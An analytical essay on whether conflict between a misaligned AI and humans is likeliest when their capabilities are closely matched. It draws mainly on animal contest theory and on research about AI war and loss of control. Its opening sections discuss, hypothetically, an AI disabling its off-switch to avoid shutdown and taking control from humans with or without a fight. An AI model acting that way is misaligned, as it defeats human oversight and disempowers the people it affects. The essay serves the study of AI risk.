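# Is conflict between AI and humans likeliest when their capabilities are closely matched?

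## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

According to the parity claim, conflict between humans and an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose goals clash with theirs is most likely while either side could still win. At first the system would be too weak to fight, and it might eventually become too strong for anyone to resist. The claim extends a pattern seen in animals, whose disputes over food, mates and territory mostly end without serious injury but are more likely to escalate when the rivals are well matched. A terrier that wants a mastiff's bone usually gives up after a growl. Two mastiffs of about the same size are more likely to start biting, because neither can tell beforehand which would win.

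Biologists have found the animal pattern in a variety of species. In *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998), Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams describe the usual expectation that each animal compares its own strength with its opponent's and withdraws if it judges that it would probably lose. Contests should therefore last longest between near-equals, where that judgement is hardest. They also discuss a damselfly whose territorial duels did not fit the rule. Researchers have done far less work on whether the pattern applies to AI.

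### Terms

A contest is a dispute over a resource that either side can end by giving up. Mantis shrimps, for example, defend cavities in coral rubble by threatening with a pair of claw-like limbs, and intruders often leave without physical contact. Escalation is the move from low-effort threats like these to exhausting or dangerous fighting. Fighting ability, which biologists call resource-holding potential (RHP), is a contestant's capacity to win an all-out fight, though some biologists use RHP more narrowly. In one model in the American Scientist article, RHP is the probability that the owner of a site would beat an intruder.

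Here, p is the AI's chance of winning if a fight occurs. Parity means that p is about one half.

A misaligned AI is a system whose goals conflict with those of the people it affects. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) calls an agent misaligned if its reward function, the score it acts to maximise, contains no penalty for harming or disempowering people. Such an agent gets no reward for harming people, but it may still gain by disabling its off-switch, because it receives no further reward once people shut it down.

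Parity is different from "human-level" skill. An AI that could do any job as well as a competent person would not necessarily have an even chance against eight billion people with armies, though a million well-coordinated copies of it, in control of important computer systems, might. Parity also depends on the opponent. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (*AI and Society*, July 2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein lists several kinds of possible combatant: one very capable agent, a swarm of identical weaker ones, or a union, company or government of different AIs. He allows for civil wars inside a state as well as wars between states. A group of AIs could reach parity with a weak state long before it reached parity with an alliance of strong ones, so there may be several periods of close matching, and any claim about "the" middle range has to specify the opponent.

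### Three curves

"Risk" here covers three quantities: the chance of a fight in which one side resists the other, the chance that humans lose control, and the expected harm. Each would change differently as AI becomes more capable.

Fights can become rarer even as losses rise. An unarmed robber who demands money from a shopkeeper of about his own size may well get into a scuffle, and perhaps half the time he leaves with nothing. If he has a gun, most shopkeepers hand over the money without a fight.

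The invented figures below apply the example to AI. The three possible outcomes are peace, a fight in which humans resist, and a takeover that humans don't resist, either because resistance looks hopeless or because they notice too late.

| | Weak AI | AI at parity | Far stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a resisted fight | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| AI's chance of winning a fight (p) | 10% | 50% | 90% |
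| Chance of a takeover without a fight | 0% | 5% | 61% |
| Chance that humans lose control | 0.5% | 25% | 70% |
| Expected harm if losing control costs 100 | 2 | 37 | 73 |
| Expected harm if losing control costs 10 | 1.6 | 14.5 | 10 |

The chance of losing control is the chance of a fight times p, plus the chance of a takeover without a fight. As the AI moves from parity to great superiority, the chance of a fight falls from 40% to 10%, while the chance of losing control rises from 25% to 70%. In the harm rows, any fight does 30 units of damage, whoever wins, and losing control adds further harm. Over the same move, total expected harm nearly doubles if that further harm is 100 units, but falls if it is 10. It stays the same at 20 units, two thirds of the damage from a fight. On these numbers, anyone who thinks a permanent loss of control is worse than a war should fear the later period more,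 even if they accept that fights are most likely at parity.

The parity claim is most naturally read as a claim about the fight curve, and it needs a fairly narrow definition of a fight. Goldstein's definition of war, a large-scale, violent and sustained conflict in pursuit of some goal, roughly fits. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "conflict" much more broadly, for any outcome in which parties with partly shared interests miss a result that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. This includes lawsuits and the exhaustion of a shared natural resource. There is no obvious reason for conflict in this broader sense to peak at parity, since two parties can ruin a common resource however their strengths compare.

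The standard picture of loss of control comes from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which describes the danger as the permanent and collective disempowerment of nearly all humans, whether by one AI system or by many. Carlsmith compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which humans disempowered without a war between the species and without any single person or institution ruling the world. Saklakov's formal model covers only the loss-of-control curve. The AI in it may "confront" its overseers for a one-off penalty, and the attempt always succeeds, so p is 1 by assumption. The model can show when the AI would gain from a takeover, but it can't represent a contest between closely matched sides.

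Expected harm can rise even without a fight or a seizure of power. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, notes that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if bargaining failed, and for humans that could be less than they had before AI existed. Suppose people would lose 40% of their former welfare if bargaining failed, because a stronger AI would outbid them for land, energy and materials. They would then be better off accepting a deal that left them with 65% than refusing it, and both sides would keep the peace even though people had lost much of their welfare. Mohseni says earlier work on bargaining between humans and AI was mostly about whether they will fight, which leaves out this kind of loss.

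### What the claim needs

For conflict to be likeliest when AI and humans are closely matched, the two sides must want incompatible things, each must be able to hurt the other, and it must be hard to predict who would win. AI capabilities must also stay close to human ones long enough for a fight to break out.

Goldstein gives two main reasons to expect incompatible goals. Developers train an AI until it behaves well rather than writing its goals directly, so its goals may differ from the ones they intended. Also, power and resources help with almost any goal, and people want them too. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, disputes that different goals lead to fighting. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander near their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away while the monkeys help the wolves find rodents.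 People and jellyfish sometimes injure each other but mostly keep apart. These cases show that different goals are not enough to cause conflict. Both sides must also want something that neither can get more easily elsewhere. Control over whether the AI stays switched on is a plausible candidate, since making either side more secure would leave the other more exposed.

For the claim to be true, each side must be able to hurt the other. A weak AI cannot do enough damage to make anyone fight it in earnest, and a very strong one may have little to fear from people. Mohseni explicitly assumes that as AI capability grows, the harm humans can do shrinks relative to what the AI can produce. If that is right, humans eventually lose the means to resist, and conflict becomes less likely. But the assumption could be wrong. If people kept a reliable way to cut the power to data centres, for example, even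 an AI far more skilled than them would have something to lose, and conflict would remain likely at much higher levels of AI capability.

Uncertainty does most of the work in the claim, and a model in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2009) makes its role fairly exact. Two individuals, i and j, have capabilities θᵢ and θⱼ, and each may claim a resource. If both claim it they fight, and the one with the greater capability wins. Individual i makes a claim only if it believes that it would win, that is, if

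θᵢ + kᵢ > θⱼ + νᵢ,

where kᵢ is i's error about its own capability and νᵢ its error about the rival's. Individual j follows the same rule. When neither makes an error, only the stronger one claims and there is no fight. A fight requires the weaker side to be wrong, and near parity it need not be very wrong. With capabilities of 52 and 50, an overestimate of slightly more than 2 points is enough. With 90 and 50, it takes more than 40.

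Errors of a given size in judging the odds cause more fights when the rivals are closely matched, which is a simple version of the parity claim. The argument depends on the errors staying about the same size at every level of capability. If people misjudged very capable AIs much more badly than modest ones, the risk of conflict could peak well above parity or flatten out. Uncertainty about who would win is also different from disagreement about the odds. Two sides that agree the odds are even can't know who would win, but they may both prefer a deal.

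The last requirement is that AI spends enough time near parity for a conflict to be likely to start. Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that misaligned systems could fall at many points between "better than human" and "arbitrarily capable", so a middle range probably exists, but this doesn't tell us how long AI would stay in it. Suppose the hazard, meaning the chance that conflict starts in a given month if it has not started already, is constant at 1%. Conflict then has about a 21% chance of starting within two years and about a 3% chance within three months. An AI that went from far below parity to far above it in a few weeks might pass through the most dangerous range with little chance of a fight, unless the speed of the change itself raised the hazard.

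### Where the idea stands in the literature

Of the formal work on AI and war, Goldstein's comes closest to the claim. He analyzes only AIs with roughly human-level power, which he calls a wide "middle" of the range of capabilities. He thinks much weaker AIs would pose little risk even if their goals conflicted with ours, and that much stronger ones would not need to bargain with us. He compares the stronger ones to people who step on ant-hills.

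This is a decision about where a bargaining model applies, not a finding that risk is highest there. Goldstein argues that war between AI and humanity is unusually likely, but he is comparing it with war between human adversaries, who know far more about one another. To show that risk peaks at a particular level of capability, he would need to compare AIs of different strengths. The causes of war he stresses, such as the fact that AI capabilities are hard to measure and may keep growing, could operate when p is 0.2 as well as when it is 0.5. His ant-hill example also doesn't show that a large gap in capabilities is safe, because ants lose their nests to walkers without any war.

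AISafety.info's introductory article *AI can win a conflict against us* suggests nearly the opposite of the parity claim. A weak AI might obey, one roughly as powerful as us might make deals or trade, and a sufficiently capable one might try to seize control. Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because the article is about attempts to take control, and those could become more common as AI grows more capable even if fewer of them met resistance and became fights. But the two views do disagree about whether close rivals would bargain because both could lose a lot in a fight, or fight because each thinks it might win.

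Nobody appears to have argued at length that the rule about evenly matched animal rivals also applies to humans and AI. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, come closest in method. They apply models from evolutionary biology to humans and AI, including the Hawk–Dove game, in which aggressive and peaceful strategies compete, and the war of attrition, in which the side willing to hold out longer wins. They do not examine what happens when the two sides are equally strong. In their simulation, a more capable AI raises the penalty for escalation, which pushes both sides towards restraint, and conflict does not peak at intermediate levels of AI capability. That result follows from how they set the penalties. The simulation is also weak evidence about a struggle for control, because its human has traits drawn from a review of decision-making in health services and its AIs represent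 chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay discusses animals at greater length and reaches a different conclusion. It argues that greater capability makes it easier for an AI to destroy humanity, but also easier to avoid humanity or cooperate with it, so capability alone gives no reason to expect catastrophe to become more likely. If that is correct, closely matched capabilities have no special importance either.

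## Why do evenly matched animals fight longest?

In many snake species, rival males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash antlers furiously but hold back when an opponent turns away and exposes its flank. Arabian oryx have such long, backward-pointing horns that two males must kneel to fight. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, treated this restraint as a puzzle, since a male that used every weapon it had might be expected to win more mates and leave more offspring. The accepted explanation was that restraint protects the species, but Maynard Smith and Price doubted that natural selection often works for the good of a species. They looked for a way in which holding back could benefit the individual animal.

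### The Hawk–Dove game

Biologists usually present the answer as a game with two strategies. A Hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it wins or is injured. A Dove only displays, and leaves if the other animal attacks. Winning the prize gives an animal V more offspring, and an injury gives it C fewer. Two Hawks each have an even chance of winning, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves get V/2 each on average.

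Suppose that V is 2, C is 10, and a share h of the population plays Hawk. The average payoffs are then:

Hawk: −4h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − 6h

Dove: 0h + 1(1 − h) = 1 − h

These are equal when h is 0.2. When Hawks are rarer than that, they do better than Doves and spread. When they are more common, they do worse and decline. The population therefore settles at 20% Hawk, which is V/C. This can mean that a fifth of the animals always fight or that every animal fights a fifth of the time. Both sides attack in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of meetings. If injuries are twice as harmful, the figure drops to 1%.

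This version of the game appears in a later paper, Maynard Smith and Parker's *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976). The 1973 model was different, as Leimar and McNamara point out in *Game theory in biology* (2023). It was a computer simulation of five strategies in which each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. An injured animal lost 100 points and a winner gained 60. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 points, while a "Mouse", which fled at the first attack, averaged +19.5. The most stable strategy was "Retaliator", which displayed but answered an attack with an attack. In a population of Retaliators, no other strategy did better, though Mouse did equally well. Other researchers soon questioned the numbers, and a mixture of Hawks and "Bullies", which attacked but backed off if the opponent hit back, also turned out to be stable.

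Both models explain why serious fights are rare, but they can't explain why fights would be more common or longer between equals, because every animal in them is equally strong. Maynard Smith and Price gave all their simulated contestants the same fighting ability. To support the parity claim, a model must include animals of different strengths and some way for them to find out about the difference.

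### What displays reveal

In a short retrospective comment, *So we all choose our own assessment rules?*, Geoff Parker (2019) lists four quantities that could matter in a contest between two animals: each animal's fighting ability and the value each places on the resource. His 1974 argument, as Leimar and McNamara summarise it, was that harmless behaviour such as pushing with antlers evolves into a test of relative fighting ability. If the test shows that one animal would clearly win a real fight, the other leaves. If the two are so similar that an imperfect test doesn't show which would win, the contest may become dangerous.

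Maynard Smith and Price had part of this idea in their 1973 paper. They remarked that an animal good at harmless fighting is probably good at dangerous fighting too, so each contestant can judge from the harmless stage how the other would perform in a dangerous fight. They left this out of their simulation.

Parker's argument doesn't imply that equal strength by itself causes fights, because a difference that both animals can see may settle a contest peacefully even when it hardly affects who would win. Maynard Smith and Parker analysed contests in which one animal is larger, both can see which one it is, and the larger is more likely to win. Suppose the larger animal wins only 51% of fights and, as above, the prize is worth 2 and an injury −10. A smaller animal that stood up to a larger one set on fighting would average 0.49 × 2 − 0.51 × 10, or about −4.1, so it does better to leave with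 nothing.

Animals can also settle a contest by a difference unrelated to strength, such as which one already holds the territory. Male swallowtail butterflies in California occupy hilltops where females come to mate, and a newcomer normally leaves when the occupant challenges it. Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment in which a biologist let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks. When he released both on the same day, they fought a long and damaging contest. Each had been treating the hilltop as its own, so neither gave way as a newcomer would.

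Fights become more likely when animals cannot reliably tell how they compare. Two stags may each judge their own antlers larger, or the antlers may be too similar to tell apart. Both problems are worst when the animals are close in size, but near-equals could still stay at peace if they had an agreed way of ranking themselves.

Displays help only if they are hard to fake. A red deer's roar is a fairly reliable guide to its strength, because a weak deer can't roar like a strong one. A mane or a ruff of hair, however, can make an animal look bigger without making it stronger. Maynard Smith and Parker found that such bluffs spread if rivals cannot detect them, and that selection then tends to favour animals that can. Some bluffs survive anyway. According to the American Scientist article, newly moulted mantis shrimps, which cannot fight, threaten intruders more often than healthy ones do and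 often drive away much stronger animals.

### Learning by fighting

Animals often learn which is stronger only once they start fighting. Maynard Smith and Parker imagined two rams butting heads in a series of rounds. Winning the contest is worth 10. The loser of each round suffers damage, which doubles every round from 1 in the first to 16 in the fifth. The rams know how unequal they are but not which is stronger.

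If the stronger ram wins 95% of rounds or more, the best rule is to give up after losing the first round, because one loss is nearly conclusive evidence that a ram is the weaker one. If the stronger ram wins 85% or 90% of rounds, a ram should carry on after losing the first round but quit if it loses the second. At 70% to 80%, it should quit only if it loses the third. When the two are exactly equal, a ram learns nothing from losing a round, and in the stable population 28% give up after one loss and 72% are willing to go on to the fourth round.

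Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar developed this idea into the sequential assessment game in 1983. They treated each bout as a noisy measurement of the difference in the animals' strength. A single bout is unreliable because an animal may slip or get a lucky angle, but these errors tend to cancel out over many bouts. Leimar and McNamara compare the process to estimating an average from a sample.

*The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict*, by Franz, van der Post and colleagues, gives a simplified version. At the end of each round, each animal gets a reading equal to its own strength minus its rival's, plus a random error, typically about 1 in size. It adds this reading to a running total that started at zero. A rising total suggests that it is the stronger animal. Once the total falls below a set level, −3 in their example, the animal concludes that it is weaker and quits.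 Each round also harms both animals. Two equals suffer 1 unit of harm each, but if their strengths differ by 1, the weaker suffers about 2.7 and the stronger about 0.4.

Franz and colleagues show two sample fights under this rule. The fight with a strength difference of 1 ended after 3 rounds, while the one with a difference of 0.3 lasted 13.

A rough calculation shows why small differences take so long to detect. Suppose that the error in each bout has a standard deviation of 1. The average of n bouts then has an error of 1/√n. For that average to favour the stronger animal 95% of the time, the true difference d must be 1.645 times as large as the error, which means that

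n = (1.645 / d)².

A difference in strength of 1 takes about 3 bouts to detect, a difference of 0.5 takes 11, and a difference of 0.1 takes 271. Halving the difference quadruples the number of bouts needed. If the animals are equally strong, no number of bouts will reveal a stronger one.

Real animals might stop before 271 bouts, because they don't have to be 95% sure before one of them quits. Under the quitting rule of Franz and colleagues, a difference of 0.1 lowers the weaker animal's total by 0.1 per bout on average, so it would reach the quitting point of −3 after 30 to 40 bouts. With so few bouts, though, random errors would quite often make the stronger animal quit first. Even two equal animals stop eventually, when a run of bad readings convinces one of them that it is losing.

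The length of a fight also depends on the value of the prize. When Franz and colleagues let the quitting level evolve, animals competing for more valuable resources came to demand more evidence before giving up, and their fights grew longer. Similarly, Parker and Rubenstein found in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1981) that selection favours short contests when fighting is very harmful relative to the value of the prize, when each round is very informative, or when the animals are very unequal. Closeness is therefore only one of several things that lengthen a fight, and two near-equals may quit before finding out who is stronger if the prize is small.

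This explains why evenly matched contests are long, but not why they become more violent. Later versions of the model added several kinds of behaviour. Displays that take little effort or risk but aren't very informative come early, and more demanding, more informative ones come later. Red deer stags roar at each other, then walk side by side, then lock antlers. A clearly weaker stag can leave after the roaring, and only pairs that still can't tell who is stronger go on to lock antlers. In this account, animals escalate to get better information, and evenly matched animals need it most. Leimar and McNamara note that contests in some species have no clear phases, and that theorists still haven't settled when and why phases should exist.

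### Fighting without comparing

Sequential assessment is a form of mutual assessment, in which an animal decides whether to quit by comparing its fighting ability with its rival's. Other models assume self-assessment, in which it considers only its own condition, the energy it has used and the injuries it has suffered. Several of these models also predict that close contests will last longest, but for different reasons.

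The oldest model is the war of attrition. Maynard Smith (1974) designed it in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* for displays that reveal nothing about who would win a fight. Whoever holds out longer gets the prize, and both sides lose more the longer they wait. No fixed time limit can be stable, because a rival that waited slightly longer would always win. The stable strategy is to give up at random, with the same small chance at every moment, however long the animal has already waited. The loss each animal is prepared to bear averages V, the value of the prize. Because the contest ends when the first animal quits, each loses V/2 on average. Each also wins half the time, so its average loss equals its average gain. Strength plays no role in the original version, so it makes no prediction about even matches.

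Later versions gave each animal its own limit. In the war of attrition without assessment, an animal persists until it has used up the time or reserves it is willing to commit. The American Scientist article applies this to damselflies, which can't see a rival's fat reserves. In the model, every male will use the same proportion of its fat, at least half, before giving up, so the male with more fat always wins even though neither has assessed the other. This strategy is stable only if reserves vary a good deal across the population.

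Suppose that each male quits after spending exactly half of its reserves. A loser with 4 units of fat quits after spending 2, whether the winner had 5 units or 50, so the length of the fight depends entirely on the loser. The closest contests are still the longest. Against winners with 10 units, a loser with 9 lasts until it has spent 4.5, and a loser with 2 lasts until it has spent 1. Anyone who plotted these results could easily conclude that the gap in reserves mattered. Briffa and Elwood (2009), in *Difficulties remain in distinguishing between mutual and self-assessment in animal contests*, warn that researchers in many studies had taken this pattern as proof of mutual assessment when it could simply reflect the strength of the loser.

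In the energetic war of attrition, which Payne and Pagel proposed in 1996, each animal's limit is an amount of energy, and animals can use energy at different rates. It makes the same predictions about strength. Payne's cumulative assessment model of 1998 adds the damage that each animal does to the other. A strong winner drives the loser to its limit sooner than an equal would. The gap in strength therefore affects how long the fight lasts, but the loser still quits because it has reached its own limit, without assessing its rival.

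| Model | Why the loser quits | If the loser is stronger | If the winner is stronger | If the gap is wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential assessment | It has evidence that it is weaker | Longer fight | Shorter fight | Shorter fight |
| War of attrition without assessment | It reaches its own limit of time or reserves | Longer | Longer, but only as a side effect | Shorter, but only as a side effect |
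| Energetic war of attrition | It reaches its own limit of energy | Longer | Longer, but only as a side effect | Shorter, but only as a side effect |
| Cumulative assessment | It reaches its own limit, sooner if the rival does more damage | Longer | Shorter | Shorter |

The side effects come from how pairs form. Only strong winners can have strong losers as opponents, and strong losers hold out longer, so fights with strong winners last longer on average even if the winner's strength doesn't affect when the loser gives up.

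These differences matter when only one side is growing stronger, as with AI and humans. Imagine a damselfly with 10 units of fat that faces rivals with 2, 10 and 20. Under self-assessment, if each animal gives up after spending half its fat, the fights end when the loser has spent 1, 5 and 5 units. Fights get longer until the two are equal and then stay the same length, because from then on the damselfly is the loser and its limit hasn't changed. Under sequential or cumulative assessment, the fight with the equal rival is the longest and the fight with the strongest rival is short again. Self-assessment alone doesn't produce the peak at parity that the claim about AI and humans requires.

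Sequential and cumulative assessment are hard to tell apart because they predict the same three effects of strength. Briffa and Elwood recommend looking at how the fight unfolds. Sequential assessment predicts that fights escalate from one phase to the next but stay at a constant intensity within each phase, whereas cumulative assessment allows the intensity to rise or fall within a phase. Fights between equals can help separate mutual assessment from pure self-assessment. Haluts, Jordan and Gov (2023) explain in *Modelling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics* that two strong equals should fight for longer than two weak equals if each goes by its own strength, but for about the same time if they go by the ratio of their strengths.

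Animals may also choose how closely to examine a rival. *Variation between Self- and Mutual Assessment in Animal Contests* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap, 2014) extended the Hawk–Dove game to a population of weak and strong animals that know their own strength but must spend effort to learn an opponent's. An animal may be able to watch a rival across a clearing without revealing anything about itself, but a tug of war informs both sides. A weak animal that tests its rival may therefore reveal its own weakness. Better information would often prevent a pointless fight, but the contestants may not both want to collect it.

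### What the models assume

All the models that compare strengths put both animals on a single graded scale. Haluts and colleagues explicitly use one number for each contestant's fighting ability, although researchers can rarely measure that ability directly. The simplification is reasonable for two stags whose weight, stamina and antler size tend to increase together. It works less well if one contestant is faster and the other hits harder, because the outcome may then depend on the kind of fight, and "evenly matched" has no single meaning.

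The basic sequential assessment model also applies only if strength stays roughly constant during the contest. Otherwise, the early bouts measure a difference that no longer exists. Real animals tire and get injured. Haluts and colleagues describe a case in which one contestant starts about 22% stronger and does damage faster than it takes it. By their formula, its advantage approaches 76% if the fight lasts long enough. Fighting can thus make a close match lopsided. Growth in strength during a contest would be even harder to model, because a losing contestant might have a good reason to hold on.

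A large gap in fighting ability deters the weaker animal only if retreat is tolerable. In the Hawk–Dove example, an animal that leaves gets 0 and can look for another prize. Suppose instead that leaving were as bad as a serious injury, at −10. An animal with only a 10% chance of winning would average 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 10, or −8.8, by fighting, so it should fight even though it will probably lose. In Maynard Smith and Price's simulation, Hawk likewise became the best strategy when retreating unhurt carried the same penalty as serious injury. Some animals do fight to the death when losers have no future chance to breed.

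Finally, the models assume that natural selection has tuned the animals' rules over a great many earlier contests. A damselfly doesn't know how much fat its opponent has, but its ancestors competed against a similar range of opponents, and those that gave up too early or too late left fewer young. Franz and colleagues ran their simulations for 5,000 generations. When the prize was small, some populations evolved a different arrangement, in which two animals that met repeatedly had a few short fights and then took turns with the resource.

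Animals without such a history may fight when one of them would have left if it had followed a well-tuned rule. Maynard Smith and Parker list this among the situations where they expect escalated fights, and mention populations that have recently interbred with another or that people have domesticated.

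## How well do studies of real animals support the rule?

To test whether close rivals fight harder, biologists usually measure a stand-in for fighting ability, such as body weight, and record how long and how violent each contest is. Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto (2019) pooled the results of many such studies in a meta-analysis, *All by myself?*, and found that contests escalated less when the rivals differed more in fighting ability, as the rule predicts. This result varied more than their others, so the strength of the effect probably depends on the species or on how researchers staged the contests.

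Mangrove killifish fit the rule well. Two fish disputing a territory display first, and the smaller one is more likely to back down at this stage if its opponent is large. Fish of similar size tend to fight. Gareth Arnott and Robert Elwood describe this work in Scientific American's *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?* and add that the fish seemed to learn nothing more about each other once the fighting began. Mantis shrimps, which settle many disputes by punching each other's armoured tails, also seem to recognise a hopeless match. According to Science News' *Fighting like an animal doesn’t always mean a duel to the death*, small ones in staged contests did not keep punching much bigger opponents.

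### An experiment with pigs

Camerlink, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of experience on contest assessment strategies*, tested the rule on 316 young pigs that had grown up among their littermates. They put two unfamiliar pigs in a pen of about 11 square metres, with no food or other prize to compete for, and waited until one retreated and did not fight back for a minute. In some pairs the weights differed by less than 5%, and in others by more than 20%. Each pig had one contest at 10 weeks old and another at 13 weeks, with a new opponent. Between contests, just over half of the pigs joined a group containing four strangers. A day later these pigs had an average of 124 scratches from bites, compared with 7 for the others.

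Many contests ended without a fight, for example when one pig bit and the other immediately retreated. The table shows how often this happened among contests with a clear winner.

| Contests settled without a fight | Similar weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| First contest | 37% (25 of 68) | 39% (29 of 75) |
| Second contest, no group fighting beforehand | 56% (19 of 34) | 73% (22 of 30) |
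| Second contest, after group fighting | 45% (19 of 42) | 74% (23 of 31) |

The weight gap made almost no difference in the first contest. In the second, unequal pairs avoided a fight 74% of the time and similar pairs 50%. Over both contests the figures were 54% and 44%, which Camerlink and colleagues call only a tendency, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about 9% of the time. The difference in the second contest looks more convincing, but it might well shrink in a repeat experiment because it is the result one would pick out after seeing the data.

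One explanation for the change is that a pig must have met one stranger before it can judge the strength of another. If so, a difference in strength prevents fights only between animals that have learned to recognise it. But the pigs were also three weeks older the second time, and Camerlink and colleagues note that they cannot separate the effect of experience from that of age.

The experiment supports the rule about whether pigs fight, but not about how severe the fights are. The weight gap did not significantly affect how long contests lasted or how many wounds the pigs received. Weight was also a rough guide to fighting ability, since winners averaged 46 kg and losers 44 kg. The pigs' sex mattered much more. In the second round, two males gave each other 3.7 times as many wounds as a male and a female did, whether or not their weights were similar.

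The pigs seem to have compared themselves with their opponents only in some circumstances. In a later contest, among pigs whose only previous experience was the first contest, the stage before any fighting lasted about 10 seconds longer for each extra kilogram the loser weighed and about 10 seconds less for each extra kilogram the winner weighed. This pattern is expected under mutual assessment. It was absent in the first contest and, more surprisingly, among the pigs that had fought in groups. Camerlink and colleagues suggest that a pig surrounded by aggressive strangers may find it too demanding to study each of them.

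### When closeness only seems to matter

Contests between unequal animals can be short simply because the loser is weak, as the war of attrition without assessment shows. In *The mismeasure of animal contests*, Taylor and Elwood (2003) simulated a population whose members assessed only their own strength, and larger differences in strength still went with shorter contests.

Closely matched animals can fight for longer even when the closeness of the match has no effect on the length of the contest. If a contest's length in minutes equals the weaker animal's strength, animals with strengths of 10 and 9 fight for 9 minutes, while animals with strengths of 10 and 2 fight for only 2. Animals with strengths of 3 and 2 also fight for only 2 minutes, although they are as closely matched as the first pair.

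In a whole population, the illusion is strong. If strengths run from 1 to 10 and every pairing is equally common, contests between animals whose strengths differ by d last (11 − d)/2 minutes on average, which is 5 minutes for a difference of 1 and 1.5 minutes for a difference of 8. A loser that is 8 points weaker must have a strength of 1 or 2, whereas a loser that is 1 point weaker could have any strength from 1 to 9. Losers of closely matched contests are therefore stronger on average, so they last longer.

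This problem undermined much of the earlier evidence. Male stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes sit at the ends of long stalks, face each other in disputes over food and females, and an early study concluded that they compare stalks. When researchers reanalysed the data and treated the winner's and loser's sizes separately, only the loser's size affected how long the contest lasted. Elwood had found the same thing in 1990 in amphipods, small shrimp-like animals whose males wrestle over females. He and Arnott recall in Scientific American that most biologists dismissed that result as an oddity.

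Pinto and colleagues used the better method, and their results mostly favour self-assessment. Contests lasted longer when the loser was stronger, but the winner's strength had no consistent effect. This was true of species that make physical contact and of species that don't. The studies of evenly matched pairs fit the parity rule even less well, because strong pairs fought for longer than weak ones.

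The same meta-analysis found less escalation between unequal rivals. The two findings could both be right if many animals, like the killifish, compare themselves with a rival before fighting and then go by their own condition once the fight has started. Closeness would then affect whether a fight begins more than how long it lasts. But the escalation result may also be misleading for the same reason as the older studies. If strong animals are more willing to escalate against any rival, fights will be more common between close rivals simply because the losers in close pairs tend to be strong.

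### Two readings of the damselfly contests

It can be hard to decide between these explanations, as the damselflies that seemed to break the rule show. In *Escalated damselfly territorial contests are energetic wars of attrition*, Marden and Waage arranged for both males in each of 13 neighbouring pairs to become residents of the same territory, so that neither would give way as an intruder. The male with more fat left at the end usually won the long aerial contest that followed. Size and features that help with flight were less often related to winning.

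Marden and Rollins (1994), in *Assessment of energy reserves by damselflies engaged in aerial contests*, extended the work and concluded that the males do assess each other. The fatter male won 17 of 25 contests shorter than 500 seconds and 20 of 21 longer ones, which would make sense if the males gradually learned which of them had more fat. Marden and Rollins also rejected the idea that a male flies until his fat falls to some fixed minimum. If losers did that, they would all finish with about the same amount of fat, but their fat varied as much as the winners' did.

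This argument rules out a fixed minimum, but not the model in which each male gives up after spending a set fraction of his fat. Under that model, losers would finish with very different amounts of fat even if none had learned anything about his rival. In their American Scientist article, Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams report that in contests longer than 500 seconds, the difference in strength explained 14% of the variation in duration, and the loser's remaining fat explained 29%. They warn against concluding that self-assessment is twice as likely, because both figures leave most of the variation unexplained. The figures also overlap, since a loser with plenty of fat is usually close to his rival in strength.

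### Dangerous contests

Mutual assessment might be most common where fights are most dangerous, because an animal that misjudges a well-armed rival could be crippled. Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, a second meta-analysis, which covered 36 species. They classed contests in 22 species as high-cost because rivals use weapons on each other, such as claws, horns or large jaws. The other 14 species either fight without weapons or compete without physical contact. The data were 80 correlations, each between contest length and the strength of either the winners or the losers.

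The results were the opposite of the prediction. In the species with costly contests, contests lasted longer when the loser was stronger, but their length had no consistent relationship with the winner's strength, as self-assessment predicts. In the low-cost species, the average correlation with contest length was not clearly different from zero for either the loser's or the winner's strength. Five of those species seemed to use self-assessment, five seemed to use mutual assessment, and four fitted neither. A difference this large between the groups would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.002).

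This is weaker confirmation of the 2019 findings than it may appear, because 72 of the 80 effect sizes came from the database that Pinto and colleagues had assembled. The results also varied widely between samples. Sampling error could not explain about 87% of that variation, and neither could species or evolutionary relatedness. An average can show what is typical of armed species, but some of them may still compare themselves with their rivals, as mantis shrimps seem to.

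Massote and colleagues also recorded which species escalate in stages, from low-risk to dangerous behaviour, and checked whether the dangerous behaviour occurred mainly between rivals of similar strength. They found escalation in 20 of the 22 species classed as high-cost and 10 of the 14 classed as low-cost. Armed animals may therefore reserve their most dangerous behaviour for close rivals, even though the length of the contest depends on the loser alone.

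An animal may ignore the strength of an opponent that could injure it because it can't gather information in the middle of a fight. Some species seem to compare themselves with rivals while displaying and stop once they make contact. Another possible reason is that animals with bigger weapons are also better at withstanding attacks. In fiddler crabs, for instance, the claws that grip hardest also have the strongest shells. Massote and colleagues favour a third explanation, that weapons evolve where losing is disastrous. A damselfly that loses a territory can look for another one or find another way to mate. If a loser has no such alternative, learning that its rival is stronger may not change what it should do.

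### Fights to the death

In *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), Enquist and Leimar modelled fights that end when one contestant gives up or dies. They found that much depends on how the value of the prize compares with the value of the animal's future.

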